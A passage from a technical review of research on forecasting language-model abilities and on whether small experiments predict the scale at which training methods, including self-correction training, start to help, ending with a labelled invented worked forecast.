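Rewarding only the second answer can fail, because the model may learn to give its best answer first and repeat it. SCoRe therefore trains the model in two stages. The first stage improves the second answer while keeping the first answer close to what the original model would have written. The second stage rewards both answers, with a bonus for turning a wrong answer into a right one and a penalty for the reverse.

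On a mathematics test, the original Gemini 1.5 Flash got 52.6% right at first and 41.4% after revision. After SCoRe training, it got 60.0% right at first and 64.4% after revision. The share of wrong answers it corrected (r) rose from about 10% to 15%, while the share of right answers it spoiled (f) fell from 30% to 2%. Most of the improvement in self-correction therefore came from spoiling fewer right answers, which is useful but requires less than finding and fixing a mistake.

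Google doesn't disclose the size of Gemini 1.5 Flash, so SCoRe gives no evidence about a minimum model size. Later work that rewarded self-checking directly does provide evidence. Chen and colleagues rewarded correct verdicts, Wang and colleagues rewarded good reflection, and both methods improved models with 1.5 billion parameters. Rewarding self-checking directly may work in smaller models than rewarding only right answers, because the model is rewarded for a good check even when it fails to solve the problem. A proper test would run both kinds of training across a wide range of model sizes, which none of these teams did.

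### What decides whether a small model improves

DeepSeek's researchers concluded from their early failures that model size was decisive. Reinforcement learning on models with 7 and 16 billion parameters produced no meaningful improvement on the AIME, and the models repeated themselves as their responses grew longer. Models with 32, 230 and 671 billion parameters improved substantially. The researchers recommended using sufficiently large models to test this kind of training.

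Another of their experiments undercuts that conclusion. They applied reinforcement learning to Qwen2-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, and it solved 22.3% of the 2024 AIME problems, compared with 7.9% for the standard post-trained version. Qwen2-Math-7B came out before OpenAI's o1, the first reasoning model, so it probably hadn't learned from a reasoning model's outputs. Seven billion parameters were therefore enough with the right pretraining. Liu and colleagues likewise found that extra mathematical pretraining raised the performance a 3-billion-parameter Llama model could reach through reinforcement learning.

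Success most plausibly requires that the base model sometimes checks its work and that checking sometimes helps. Greater scale makes both more likely, but so can better data. But examples alone may not be enough. Kou and colleagues fine-tuned a model to write "wait", and reinforcement learning then removed the word. The credit calculation predicts this if solutions with the word were right less often than those without it.

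Researchers can test this condition before paying for a larger model. They can sample a few thousand solutions from the small base model, count how many contain a real check, and compare the accuracy of solutions with and without a check on the same problem. If checks are rare, they can add examples of checking and repeat the training. If checks are common but don't help, the model may not have learned enough to detect its mistakes, and more examples probably wouldn't help much. A small model that still failed after learning to make useful checks would be much better evidence for a minimum size than a single failed run.

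## Forecasts of model abilities checked against results

If emergent abilities can't be predicted, forecasts should fail where abilities improve suddenly. In a few cases, researchers have tested this by recording a forecast before the result existed. More often they ran a backtest, fitting a curve to the results of weaker models and checking it against stronger models that already existed. Backtests are weaker evidence because researchers can adjust a method, even unintentionally, until it gives the known answer.

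### What OpenAI predicted about GPT-4

The best-known advance forecast appears in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). Shortly after GPT-4's training began, OpenAI very accurately predicted the model's final loss on the company's own code, using only models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute.

OpenAI also predicted GPT-4's performance on HumanEval, a test in which models write short Python functions and a program checks whether they work. This time the smaller models had used at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The fitted formula was

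average of −log(pass rate) = α × C^(−k)

where C is training compute, α and k come from the fit, and the pass rate is the share of a model's attempts at a problem that work. OpenAI sorted the problems into six groups by difficulty and registered predictions before training ended. The prediction for the third-easiest group was very accurate, and most of the others were nearly as good. GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

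This is good evidence that developers can predict a score on a useful task, not just the loss, across a thousandfold gap in compute. But OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems. The formula requires pass rates above zero, so it works only for problems that the small models sometimes solve. OpenAI suggested that the same relationship holds for every problem, but the forecast didn't cover the cases where an ability would have seemed to appear suddenly.

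Extrapolation would have failed on another task, hindsight neglect, which asks whether someone was right to take a bet. A man who takes a bet with a 90% chance of losing $100 and a 10% chance of winning $5 has made a bad decision, even if he wins. The solved examples in the prompt are misleading because every good bet in them wins and every bad bet loses. Among earlier models, larger ones did worse, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

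One plausible explanation is that models first got better at picking up the misleading pattern and only later at weighing the odds. Self-correction could follow a similar course. It might do more harm as models grow, until they can judge their answers well enough for it to help. However, OpenAI did not disclose GPT-4's size or training data, so scale alone may not explain the reversal.

### Measuring very low success rates

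Forecasting an emergent ability is hard partly because all the small models score zero. *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) addresses this with PassUntil, a method in which a model keeps answering a question until it has succeeded once or twice, up to a limit of about 100,000 attempts. If the second success comes on attempt 40,000, the estimated success rate is 2/40,000, or 0.005%.

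They assume that the success rate is e^(−c/N^α), where N is the number of parameters. This has the same form as OpenAI's formula, with parameters in place of compute. If a small model succeeds 0.01% of the time and α is 0.3, the formula gives a success rate of 1% for a model ten times as large, 10% for one a hundred times as large and 31% for one a thousand times as large. The smallest model would almost certainly score zero on an ordinary test, but someone who had measured its 0.01% success rate could have predicted the rise.

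Hu and colleagues trained two series of models, fitted curves to those with 0.03 to 1.5 billion parameters, and predicted the success rate of a model with 2.4 billion. These are their most detailed predictions, which fit a separate curve for each question:

| Test | Predicted | Actual | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, models trained on code | 5.99% | 5.99% | 0.05% |
| HumanEval, models trained on code and other text | 4.40% | 4.28% | 2.9% |
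| Reasoning about dates | 0.352% | 0.346% | 1.7% |
| Naming a film from emoji | 0.311% | 0.261% | 19% |

The abstract highlights the 0.05% error, which must be partly luck given the other three errors. The forecasts also didn't extrapolate very far, since the largest model had only 1.6 times as many parameters as the next largest and about 2.6 times the training compute. Its success rates were still low, so the experiment shows that researchers can measure and extrapolate tiny success rates, but not that the extrapolation would hold as an ability went from rare to reliable.

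Hu and colleagues also found tasks that their formula did not fit. On five of eight tasks that required models to pick up unusual patterns from examples, success rose faster than the formula allows. On the other three, at least one of the smallest models never succeeded, even in 100,000 attempts. The researchers prove that a chain of reasoning steps, each following the formula, can't cause this acceleration, because the hardest step eventually limits the whole chain. They suggest that a model has several ways of solving a task, and that one that starts out worse but improves faster eventually overtakes the others.

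Self-checking could produce this pattern. A model can get an answer right the first time or by correcting a mistake. If small models almost never correct their mistakes, their success rates depend almost entirely on their first attempts. A curve fitted to those rates would underestimate larger models that had learned to correct themselves. Hu and colleagues fitted their explanation after seeing the results, and they say they can't yet predict such cases.

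PassUntil could measure how often a small model repairs a wrong answer to an open-ended question. It wouldn't work for true-or-false verdicts, because a model that guesses is right half the time.

### Fine-tuning small models to preview an ability

Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, found that fine-tuning on a task makes the ability appear in weaker models than prompting does, and that more examples make it appear in even weaker ones. They therefore fine-tuned small models on different numbers of examples and extrapolated back to the handful in a prompt to predict how capable a model must be before prompting is enough.

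They measure scale by pretraining loss, L, and assume that the score stays flat until the loss falls below a threshold, E:

score = B + A × max(E − L, 0)

B is the score from guessing, and A is how steeply the score rises after the threshold. With D training examples, the threshold is E = k × (log D)^α + C, where k, α and C come from the fit. Suppose, as an invented example, that α is 1 and the ability appears at a loss of 2.1 with 5,000 training examples, 2.0 with 500 and 1.9 with 50. With five examples in a prompt and no fine-tuning, it should then appear at 1.8.

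Snell and colleagues fitted the formula to copies of a 3-billion-parameter model saved at different points in training, then checked it against models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. On all four tests, the predicted threshold was within 0.1 of the true one. They then left out the later copies to see how early they could forecast each ability. The forecasts worked with 4.3 times less compute than the ability required on MMLU and 3.9 times less on school mathematics problems, but only 2.3 times less on a grammar test and 1.9 times less on commonsense questions.

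Snell and colleagues acknowledge that forecasting across 4.3 times the compute is a much shorter reach than OpenAI's factor of 1,000. But their small models were still near chance, while OpenAI's could already solve the problems sometimes. For models trained on the same text, 4.3 times the compute is slightly less than the gap between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. An error of 0.1 in the loss can also be large. In another experiment, the researchers equated a fall of 0.15 with going from 70 to 325 billion parameters, so an error of 0.1 there would correspond to a roughly two- to threefold difference in model size.

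That experiment used APPS, a set of difficult programming problems on which every LLaMA 2 model scored close to zero. Snell and colleagues predicted that the ability would appear at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. They couldn't check this because the largest LLaMA 2 model had 70 billion. The other results were backtests. In one of them, they used the method to predict correctly which of two sets of pretraining data would lead to the ability at a higher loss, and therefore in weaker models.

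Their results also bear on the dispute over metrics. The threshold on MMLU and the commonsense questions remained when they scored models by the probability of the right answer. Du and colleagues had found the same for MMLU with their own models.

For metacognitive training, the most useful finding is that the model size at which an ability appears depends on the number of fine-tuning examples. Fine-tuning on 29 examples of reasoning helped a 32-billion-parameter model much more than smaller ones, and Snell and colleagues' results suggest that more examples would lower the size needed. But their method predicts when an ability will appear through prompting, not how much a given amount of training will help a larger model. They also warn that fine-tuning on one task may be less informative about abilities that combine many skills, as checking a long proof probably does.

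### Predicting one test from others

Few researchers can train a series of models, but hundreds of trained models are public. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, compared the scores of 77 public models from 21 families on eight standard tests. The scores were so closely correlated that three numbers per model captured about 97% of the variation. The first number, which accounts for nearly 80%, roughly measures general ability. The other two mostly reflect reasoning and programming.

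Ruan and colleagues predict a new test score from these three numbers, S₁ to S₃, with an S-shaped curve:

log(score/(1 − score)) = β₁S₁ + β₂S₂ + β₃S₃ + α

Within a model family, each number rises roughly in proportion to the logarithm of training compute. Families differ in how much ability they get from the same compute, so graphs that plot several families together against compute are noisy.

They tried this on tasks from the 2022 catalogue of emergent abilities. For two tasks that did not involve arithmetic, they fitted the curve to 47 models trained with no more compute than the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, and tested it on 30 models trained with more. For the arithmetic tasks, they set the compute limit at a quarter of that, because too many of the weaker models already had close to perfect scores. The predictions were accurate, and much better than predictions from compute or parameters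 alone.

The fitted curve for answering questions in Persian rises smoothly, but a researcher with only three or four models could easily mistake the improvement for a sudden jump. For models as efficient as Llama 2, the curve gives a score of about 0.2% at 8.4 × 10²¹ FLOP, and successive tenfold increases in compute raise the score to 2%, 16% and 66%.

Ruan and colleagues also published their fitted formulas in May 2024 and promised to test them on later models. By September they had tested them on 20 new models, including Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters, and the predictions for the emergent tasks matched the results well. In the backtests, the formulas fit less well for transliterating from the phonetic alphabet, the task on which LaMDA's loss had changed abruptly. The researchers suggest that the eight standard tests may not cover the skills this task requires.

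These results count against the view that emergent abilities are inherently unpredictable. But Ruan and colleagues needed each new model's scores on the standard tests, which are available only after the model is trained. Forecasting the abilities of an untrained model would also require predicting those scores from its planned compute, which adds another source of error. Berti and colleagues describe a related method that uses simpler proxy tasks. With that method, emergent abilities were harder to predict than others, but not impossible.

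### Predicting the gains from a technique

Ruan and colleagues also forecast how much two techniques would help, which is closer to forecasting a crossover scale. One was chain-of-thought prompting, which Wei and colleagues had listed as an emergent technique. The other was self-consistency, in which a model writes several chains of thought and the most common answer is used. For school mathematics problems, they fitted one curve to scores without the technique and another to scores with it, and the gap between the curves is the predicted gain.

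Curves fitted to weaker models predicted the scores of stronger ones well, both with and without chain-of-thought prompting and self-consistency. The gain from chain-of-thought prompting grew much more with model ability than the extra gain from self-consistency. The chain-of-thought gain grew most in models that were improving at general knowledge and programming, but improvement on commonsense questions did not necessarily increase it.

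The scale at which chain-of-thought started to help also depended on training data. Microsoft's Phi models, which were trained partly on synthetic text, benefited at much lower compute than other families, but their gains then grew more slowly. Models trained mainly on code showed a milder version of the same pattern. A forecast based on one family could therefore be wrong about the scale at which chain-of-thought starts to help another.

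When newer models came out, the predictions for these mathematics problems were reasonable, but those for scores without chain-of-thought were, in the researchers' words, "a bit off". Such errors matter more for predicting gains than for predicting scores. If a forecaster correctly predicts a score of 60% with a technique, but predicts 30% without it when the actual score is 40%, the true gain is 20 points instead of 30.

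The same approach could work for metacognitive training. Researchers would have to train models from several families with the same method and measure each one before and after. This might not take many models, since Ruan and colleagues found that 12 well-chosen models gave nearly the same curves as all 47. They also recommend sets of 8 or 12 models with at most 7 billion parameters. But they tested only prompting techniques and left fine-tuning to future work. Gains from fine-tuning also depend on the examples and the amount of training, so their curve could be less regular.

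### How often scores scale irregularly

The successful forecasts cover a small selection of tasks. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) found that only 18 of 46 tasks from an earlier project (39%) improved in a simple, predictable way as pretraining loss fell. On the others, scores got worse, changed direction, were very noisy, showed no trend or rose suddenly.

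Only the last of these patterns resembles emergence. A noisy score might become predictable with more questions, and a test with no trend may show one with better models. On BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, one group's models showed no trend because their losses were too similar, but a trend appeared in another group's models, whose losses covered a wider range. The 39% figure is therefore a reason not to assume that a new test will scale predictably, but it is not the chance that a forecast will succeed.

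The details of an experiment can also change the pattern. On a commonsense test, scores changed direction in one project but improved steadily in another, which used a different number of answer options. The text researchers use to measure loss also matters. Models trained on one dataset looked better than models trained on another when Lourie and colleagues measured loss on web text, but worse when they measured it on computer code.

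*Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) suggests that pretraining loss corresponds closely to ability as long as the pretraining data stays the same, even if the architecture changes. The paper also notes that predictions get harder when a model goes through several stages of training, since problems at each stage add up. Metacognitive training adds another stage, so loss thresholds from pretraining may be a poor guide to when it will work.

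Multiple-choice scoring also weakens the link between training compute and test results. In a 2024 paper, Schaeffer and colleagues measured how closely each question's score followed compute, using five model families and 12 benchmarks. On a science exam, the log-probability of the right answer had a correlation above 0.75 with compute for about 90% of questions. That figure fell to 40% when they used the right answer's share of the probability given to the listed options. Accuracy followed compute even less closely.

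The probabilities of the wrong options cause this loss of predictability. Their effects don't cancel out over many questions, and the Brier score also depends on them, so using it doesn't solve the problem. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest extrapolating the probability of every wrong option on every question, but they don't know whether this would be accurate enough.

A model that judges whether its own answer is true or false is answering a multiple-choice question with two options. Forecasting how well models check themselves this way would therefore require predicting the probabilities they assign to both "true" and "false".

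### A forecast for the start of 2026

In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (February 2025), Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues forecast benchmark scores for specific dates. One benchmark was SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects that models have to fix by changing the code. They fitted a straight line to the best models' ratings over time on Chatbot Arena, where people choose between two models' responses, then used an S-shaped curve to convert ratings into benchmark scores. When they backtested the method on other benchmarks, in some cases forecasting only two months ahead, the typical error was about 10 percentage points.

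The forecast depended heavily on elicitation, meaning the tools, prompts and extra attempts that developers give a model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the problems with Pimpale and colleagues' simple set-up and 62% in the best public system built on it. For January 2026, they predicted 54% with a simple set-up and 87% with the best one, though the paper's introduction gives 55% and 85%.

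In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026), OpenAI reported that the top score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. The high forecast was therefore 4 to 6 points too high, which is within the method's usual error. The low forecast is harder to check because published scores often come from more elaborate set-ups than the forecasters'.

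However, the benchmark had become a poor measure of ability. OpenAI audited the problems that models often failed, which made up 27.6% of the total, and found that at least 59.4% of them had tests that rejected correct solutions. That is about 16% of the whole benchmark, so a model that wrote only correct code might score no more than 84%. Pimpale and colleagues' curve assumed that 100% was possible. Leaked solutions in training data, by contrast, made some scores too high. OpenAI concluded that the benchmark was no longer informative about the best models and recommended a different one. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, also labels the benchmark as flawed on its page *SWE-bench Verified*.

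Pimpale and colleagues expected the best systems to reach 90% around March 2026, with a 95% interval from October 2025 to September 2027. For RE-Bench, a test of AI research engineering, they had scores from only eight models, and their interval for matching human experts was wider, from August 2025 to May 2033. They warned that their forecasts, which did not account for models that use more computation to reason before answering, might be too cautious. A trend over release dates also assumes steady progress, but progress has recently accelerated.

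The SWE-bench forecast provides little evidence about whether anyone can predict a jump in ability. When Pimpale and colleagues made it, models could already solve between a third and two thirds of the problems, so the forecast extrapolated an ability that had appeared before then.

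## Whether small experiments show which training methods will work in large models

Developers have to choose the methods for a large training run before it starts, mostly from results on small models. Two well-known methods that seemed to need large models soon worked in much smaller ones. Other methods have helped small models more than large ones.

### Two thresholds that fell

Chain-of-thought prompting is the best-known method that seemed to need a large model. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) put a few worked examples in the prompt and tested models with 350 million to 540 billion parameters. Scores improved only in models with around 100 billion parameters or more. Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical reasoning and did worse than when they answered directly. In the large models, writing a row of dots before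 the answer gave almost no benefit, so the reasoning itself mattered.

The threshold turned out to be specific to prompting. In *Large Language Models Are Reasoning Teachers*, Ho, Schmid and Yun (2022) had a 175-billion-parameter model write out solutions, kept those with the right final answer, and fine-tuned much smaller models on them. The table shows the share of problems a 6.7-billion-parameter model solved on three sets of arithmetic word problems.

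| Method | MultiArith | SVAMP | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt with worked examples | 10.0% | 11.3% | 2.5% |
| Fine-tuning on answers alone | 15.0% | 20.7% | 6.1% |
| Fine-tuning on one written solution per question | 33.3% | 12.7% | 6.8% |
| Fine-tuning on up to 64 solutions per question | 53.3% | 30.3% | – |

On SVAMP, training on one written solution per question worked worse than training on answers alone, but training on up to 64 worked better. More training data thus reversed the apparent effect of reasoning without any change in model size. Even a model with 0.3 billion parameters learned to track a flipped coin with 99% accuracy, while the untrained 6.7-billion-parameter model did no better than guessing. The trained models still struggled with harder problems, as the GSM8K column shows.

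Newer models have lowered the threshold for prompting too. *Unveiling Reasoning Thresholds in Language Models* (Hsiao and Dutta, 2025) tested chain-of-thought prompts on 23 models with fewer than 10 billion parameters and put the threshold for reasoning at about 1.6 billion. On a commonsense test with five options per question, GPT-2 XL scored 20% and Stable LM 2 scored 43%. But Stable LM 2 has only 7% more parameters, so the gap is more likely due to its being a much newer model with different training data. The OpenELM models, which have up to 3 billion parameters, didn't fit the pattern at all.

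Hsiao and Dutta's other thresholds are no more reliable. They put the threshold for proof by cases at about 1.1 billion parameters, yet an OpenELM model with 0.27 billion got 41% of these proofs right. They also measured scores with chain-of-thought prompting, not gains over answering directly, so 1.6 billion isn't a crossover scale in the sense of the 2022 result.

Instruction fine-tuning followed a similar course. One team found that it harmed models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, and suspected that learning about 40 training tasks had used up those models' capacity. But another team's 11-billion-parameter model soon benefited from it. That model had an encoder-decoder design, in which one part of the network reads the whole prompt in both directions before another part writes the answer. The 8-billion-parameter limit may therefore have depended more on the first team's model design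 and training than on capacity.

In both cases, researchers lowered the threshold by leaving less for the model to work out. Fine-tuning teaches the method directly, so the model doesn't have to infer it from a prompt. Better pretraining can also help, because a model trained on a lot of step-by-step reasoning needs less instruction. If metacognitive training fails on a small model, researchers might therefore want to try more examples, or a better-pretrained model of the same size, before trying a larger one.

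### Gains that shrink as models grow

Some methods have the opposite problem. An optimizer is the rule for adjusting a model's parameters after each batch of training text. AdamW has long been the standard optimizer, and developers of newer ones have often claimed that theirs train a model up to twice as fast.

Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, compared the optimizer AdamW with ten alternatives on models with 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters. They tuned settings such as the learning rate separately for each optimizer. At 0.1 billion parameters, AdamW needed about 1.4 times as much text as the best alternatives to reach the same loss. At 1.2 billion, it needed only 1.1 times as much, and models trained with the alternatives no longer scored higher on benchmarks. A curve fitted to the results predicts that Muon, one of the best alternatives,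 would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters.

Many of the earlier claims came from comparisons with poorly tuned baselines. Changing only the learning rate in a widely copied AdamW set-up made it up to twice as fast, a speedup as large as most of the claimed improvements. Wen and colleagues also found that the ranking of two optimizers could reverse during a single run, so a comparison partway through training can pick the wrong one.

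Tuning may also explain the shrinking gains. Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, derived rules for how the learning rate and other settings should change as a model grows. With these rules, Muon and two similar optimizers stayed about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW in models with 0.19 to 1.4 billion parameters. With the wrong rules, the advantage quickly vanished.

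Small tuning errors matter because loss falls slowly with compute. If loss is proportional to compute^(−0.05), a 2% difference in loss is equivalent to about a 40% difference in compute, so a learning rate that raises a large model's loss by 2% would cancel a 1.4-fold speedup.

The disagreement is unresolved. Wen and colleagues used smaller models to predict the best settings for their largest ones, and checked the prediction for AdamW with a full search. If the prediction was less accurate for Muon, they would have underestimated Muon. Neither team trained a model with 7 billion parameters. The developers of Kimi K2, which has about a trillion parameters, used a variant of Muon, so the optimizer can work at that size, but this doesn't show that AdamW would have done worse.

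The same problem could affect metacognitive training. If researchers tune a method on a 1.5-billion-parameter model and reuse the settings at 14 billion, the gain may shrink because the settings don't suit the larger model. If they tune it only on the large model, they may wrongly conclude that it doesn't work on small ones.

### Progress that depended on scale

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) asked how much of the past improvement in training methods depended on scale. They measured each innovation by its compute-equivalent gain, or how many times more compute the old method needs to match the new one. An earlier estimate put the total gain from 2012 to 2023 at 22,000-fold.

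They first removed innovations one at a time from a small model. Removing most of them changed the required compute by less than a factor of two. The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the separate effects predicted a 21.7-fold gain, but the innovations together gave only a 7.9-fold gain.

The gain from replacing LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text one token at a time, with transformers grew with scale. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach one level of loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. Extrapolating to the compute of a typical notable model in 2023, about 10²² FLOP, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that this change reduced the compute needed by a factor of 352. They attribute another factor of 3.7 to the switch to Chinchilla's balance between parameters and text, which also matters more at larger scales. All the other innovations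 together contributed a factor of 2.6, and the three factors multiply to about 3,360. On a logarithmic scale, the two scale-dependent changes make up 88% of that total.

A new training method can be worse than the old one at small scale and better at large scale even if its gain grows smoothly with compute. As an invented example, define the gain as the old method's compute divided by the new method's compute for the same performance, and suppose it is proportional to compute^0.2 and equals 2 at 10¹⁹ FLOP. At 10²³ FLOP the gain is about 13. At 10¹⁷ FLOP it is 0.8, so the new method needs 25% more compute than the old one and looks like a failure. The two methods are equal at about 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, although the gain doesn't change suddenly there. Gundlach and colleagues raise the possibility of methods that hurt small models and help large ones, but the transformer already had an advantage in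 their small experiments.

The 88% figure is fragile. The researchers' largest transformer had 29 million parameters. If they trained it at Chinchilla's ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter, it used around 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the estimate for 2023 extrapolates to about 100,000 times as much compute. The researchers also acknowledge that better settings for the LSTM could narrow its gap with the transformers.

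Their conclusion conflicts with *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), the source of the 22,000-fold estimate. It fitted curves to published models and found that improvements in the scaling exponents, which would make gains grow with scale, had contributed almost nothing. But newer models have usually also been larger, so it is hard to tell in published results whether a gain comes from scale or from newer methods. Controlled experiments avoid that problem but have to be small. The evidence that the transformer's advantage grew with compute is fairly strong, but the size of that advantage in 2023 is uncertain.

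*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts that progress has helped more at large scales. It models an extreme case in which better algorithms raise ability only when there is enough training compute to use them. Small experiments would then show no benefit from an algorithm too advanced for their compute.

### Choosing training data with small models

Small experiments are quite good at comparing sets of training data. For *DataDecide* (2025), Magnusson, Tai and colleagues trained 1,050 models, using 25 mixtures of text, 14 model sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, and three random seeds for each combination. They then compared the mixtures in pairs and checked how often the one that worked better in a small model also worked better at 1 billion parameters.

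In pairwise comparisons of 25 data mixtures, the mixture that did better in 150-million-parameter models also did better in the large models about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The small models used about 2% as much compute as the large ones. Fitting scaling laws to several model sizes did no better for the same compute, even though a fitted curve, unlike a ranking at one size, can in principle predict that one mixture will overtake another.

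The success of the simple ranking suggests that few mixtures changed rank by much. Magnusson and colleagues often saw the curves cross, but many of the crossings could be noise, since two runs of the same 1-billion-parameter model with different seeds could easily differ by two percentage points.

The small models almost always failed two programming tests, so their accuracy was no use for choosing data. When the researchers instead used the probability the models assigned to the right answer, about 80% of their choices were correct. Switching metrics didn't help on two mathematics tests.

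For metacognitive training, this suggests using small models to choose between sets of examples, such as critiques by the model itself and critiques by a stronger one. Small-model results are weaker evidence about whether training on either set is better than no metacognitive training. If neither set helps a small model, how the two sets rank will mostly reflect chance.

### Extrapolating reinforcement learning

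Researchers can also extrapolate a single method over a longer run. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on reinforcement learning and fitted the results with an S-shaped curve:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀)/(1 + (M/C)^B)

R is the share of problems the model solves after training with compute C, R₀ is the share at the start, and A is the ceiling that the score approaches. M is the compute at which the model has made half of the possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. For the best method, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run on an 8-billion-parameter model closely predicted the score up to 100,000 GPU-hours.

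Their experiments also show why short tests can mislead. Methods that led at first could end up behind, because a method can improve quickly and have a low ceiling. Allowing longer responses, for example, slowed early progress but raised the final score. Here is an invented case in which both methods start at 20% and B is 1:

| | Ceiling (A) | Halfway point (M) | Score after 2,000 GPU-hours | Score after 20,000 GPU-hours |
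|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method 1 | 50% | 1,000 GPU-hours | 40% | 49% |
| Method 2 | 60% | 3,000 GPU-hours | 36% | 55% |

The second method overtakes the first at 5,000 GPU-hours. A researcher could predict this by fitting both curves, but would choose the wrong method by comparing only the scores at 2,000 GPU-hours.

This crossover happens as a single model is trained with more compute, not as model size increases. Khatri and colleagues also trained a larger model, Llama 4 Scout, and a curve fitted to Scout's own early results again predicted the rest of the run. Scout beat the smaller model's final score with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute, but they left predictions across model sizes to future work. Researchers can use their method to judge whether a run on a small model is worth continuing, but not whether a training technique that fails on that model would work on one ten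 times larger.

The predictions are also less reliable outside the training subject. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained a 14-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems. They fitted curves to the first 200 steps, then continued training to step 350, nearly doubling the compute. The curves predicted mathematics scores well but were less reliable for programming and planning. A forecast for self-checking based on mathematics results might therefore fail on other subjects.

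In October 2025, the philosopher Toby Ord gave a less favourable reading of how reinforcement learning scales. From charts that OpenAI had published for its reasoning model o1, Ord estimated that 100 times as much reinforcement learning raised the score on a mathematics competition from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, raising the score from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. Letting the model use 100 times as much computation to answer raised the score from about 20% to 80%. Ord argued that most of the benefit of reinforcement learning came from teaching models to use longer reasoning, which increases the computation needed for every answer.

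Companies could afford such increases at first because reinforcement learning was a tiny part of the total cost. If it takes 1% as much compute as pretraining, a tenfold increase adds only 9% to the total. Once it takes as much as pretraining, a tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5.

Ord and Khatri's team could both be right, since a gain can be predictable and still take a lot of compute. But their numbers differ a lot. In the comparisons by Khatri's team, B was about 2 for the best method, so going from 20% to 80% of the way to the ceiling took only about four times as much compute. B would have to be about 0.3 for the same gain to take 10,000 times as much. One reason may be that Khatri's team measured progress towards the ceiling of one model and one method. Raising the ceiling could take a better method, longer responses or a larger model.

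Ord's estimate also rests on a few charts, mostly of results from one competition, and some of the charts have no numbers on the compute axis. AI progress has accelerated since then, which counts against Ord's expectation of slower progress, though not directly against the estimate of how much compute reinforcement learning needs. The lesson for metacognitive training is to compare models at the same response length, because otherwise a reward for self-checking might seem to improve a model's judgement when it has mainly taught the model to write more.

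### A worked forecast for self-correction

Nobody has yet shown that small experiments can predict the crossover scale of a metacognitive training method. A forecast could build on the formula for self-correction, Δ = (1 − a)r − af, in which a is accuracy before revision, r is the share of wrong answers that revision repairs and f is the share of right answers that it spoils. The procedure has four steps:

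1. Train several models of different sizes on the same data, apply the method to each, and measure a, r and f on the same questions.
2. Fit a curve for each of the three rates against a measure of capability.
3. Extrapolate the curves and find where Δ reaches zero.
4. Calculate the range of crossover scales that the data allow.

The numbers in the following example are invented. It uses training compute as a proxy for capability, which is reasonable when the models share the same data and design. The first three rows represent measurements, and the last two represent forecasts.

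| Training compute (FLOP) | Accuracy (a) | Repaired (r) | Spoiled (f) | Change in accuracy (Δ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ | 20% | 2.0% | 20% | −2.4 points |
| 10²¹ | 30% | 3.2% | 14% | −2.0 points |
| 10²² | 42% | 5.2% | 10% | −1.2 points |
| 10²³ (forecast) | 55% | 8.2% | 6.8% | −0.1 points |
| 10²⁴ (forecast) | 68% | 12.8% | 4.7% | +1.0 points |

The method harms all three models, so a researcher who looked only at the direction of the effect would probably drop it. Each forecast is a straight line fitted to the log-odds of a rate, log(p/(1 − p)), against the logarithm of compute. Using log-odds keeps every predicted rate between 0% and 100%. Based on the three lines, the predicted crossover is at about 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP, roughly 12 times the compute of the largest model tested.

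Extrapolating Δ itself with a straight line would put the crossover at about 10²⁴ FLOP, nearly ten times higher. The net effect does not show that repairs are becoming more common, spoiled answers rarer, and that rising accuracy is leaving fewer mistakes to repair.

The estimated crossover is much less certain than the neat curves make it look. With 2,000 test questions, the smallest model repairs only 32 answers. Allowing for chance in all the measurements, the 95% interval for the crossover starts at about 10²² FLOP and has no upper limit, so the method may never help. With 20,000 questions, the interval narrows to between about 4 × 10²² and 8 × 10²³ FLOP. The researcher should report the interval, because a single figure would greatly overstate the precision.

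Even that range depends on the lines staying straight. If r levelled off at 8%, perhaps because revision could not fix the remaining mistakes, revision would still lower accuracy by 0.6 points at 10²⁴ FLOP and would not help at any scale. The interval also leaves out differences between training runs, so each model size needs several random seeds.

The researcher can check the forecast with less compute by first training an intermediate model. At 3 × 10²² FLOP, the fitted lines predict a change of about −0.7 points, along with separate values for a, r and f. The researcher can record these predictions before training that model, then abandon the forecast if the results clearly disagree. Checking a, r and f separately makes this a better test, because two errors could cancel out and leave Δ correct by accident.

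### When the training data changes

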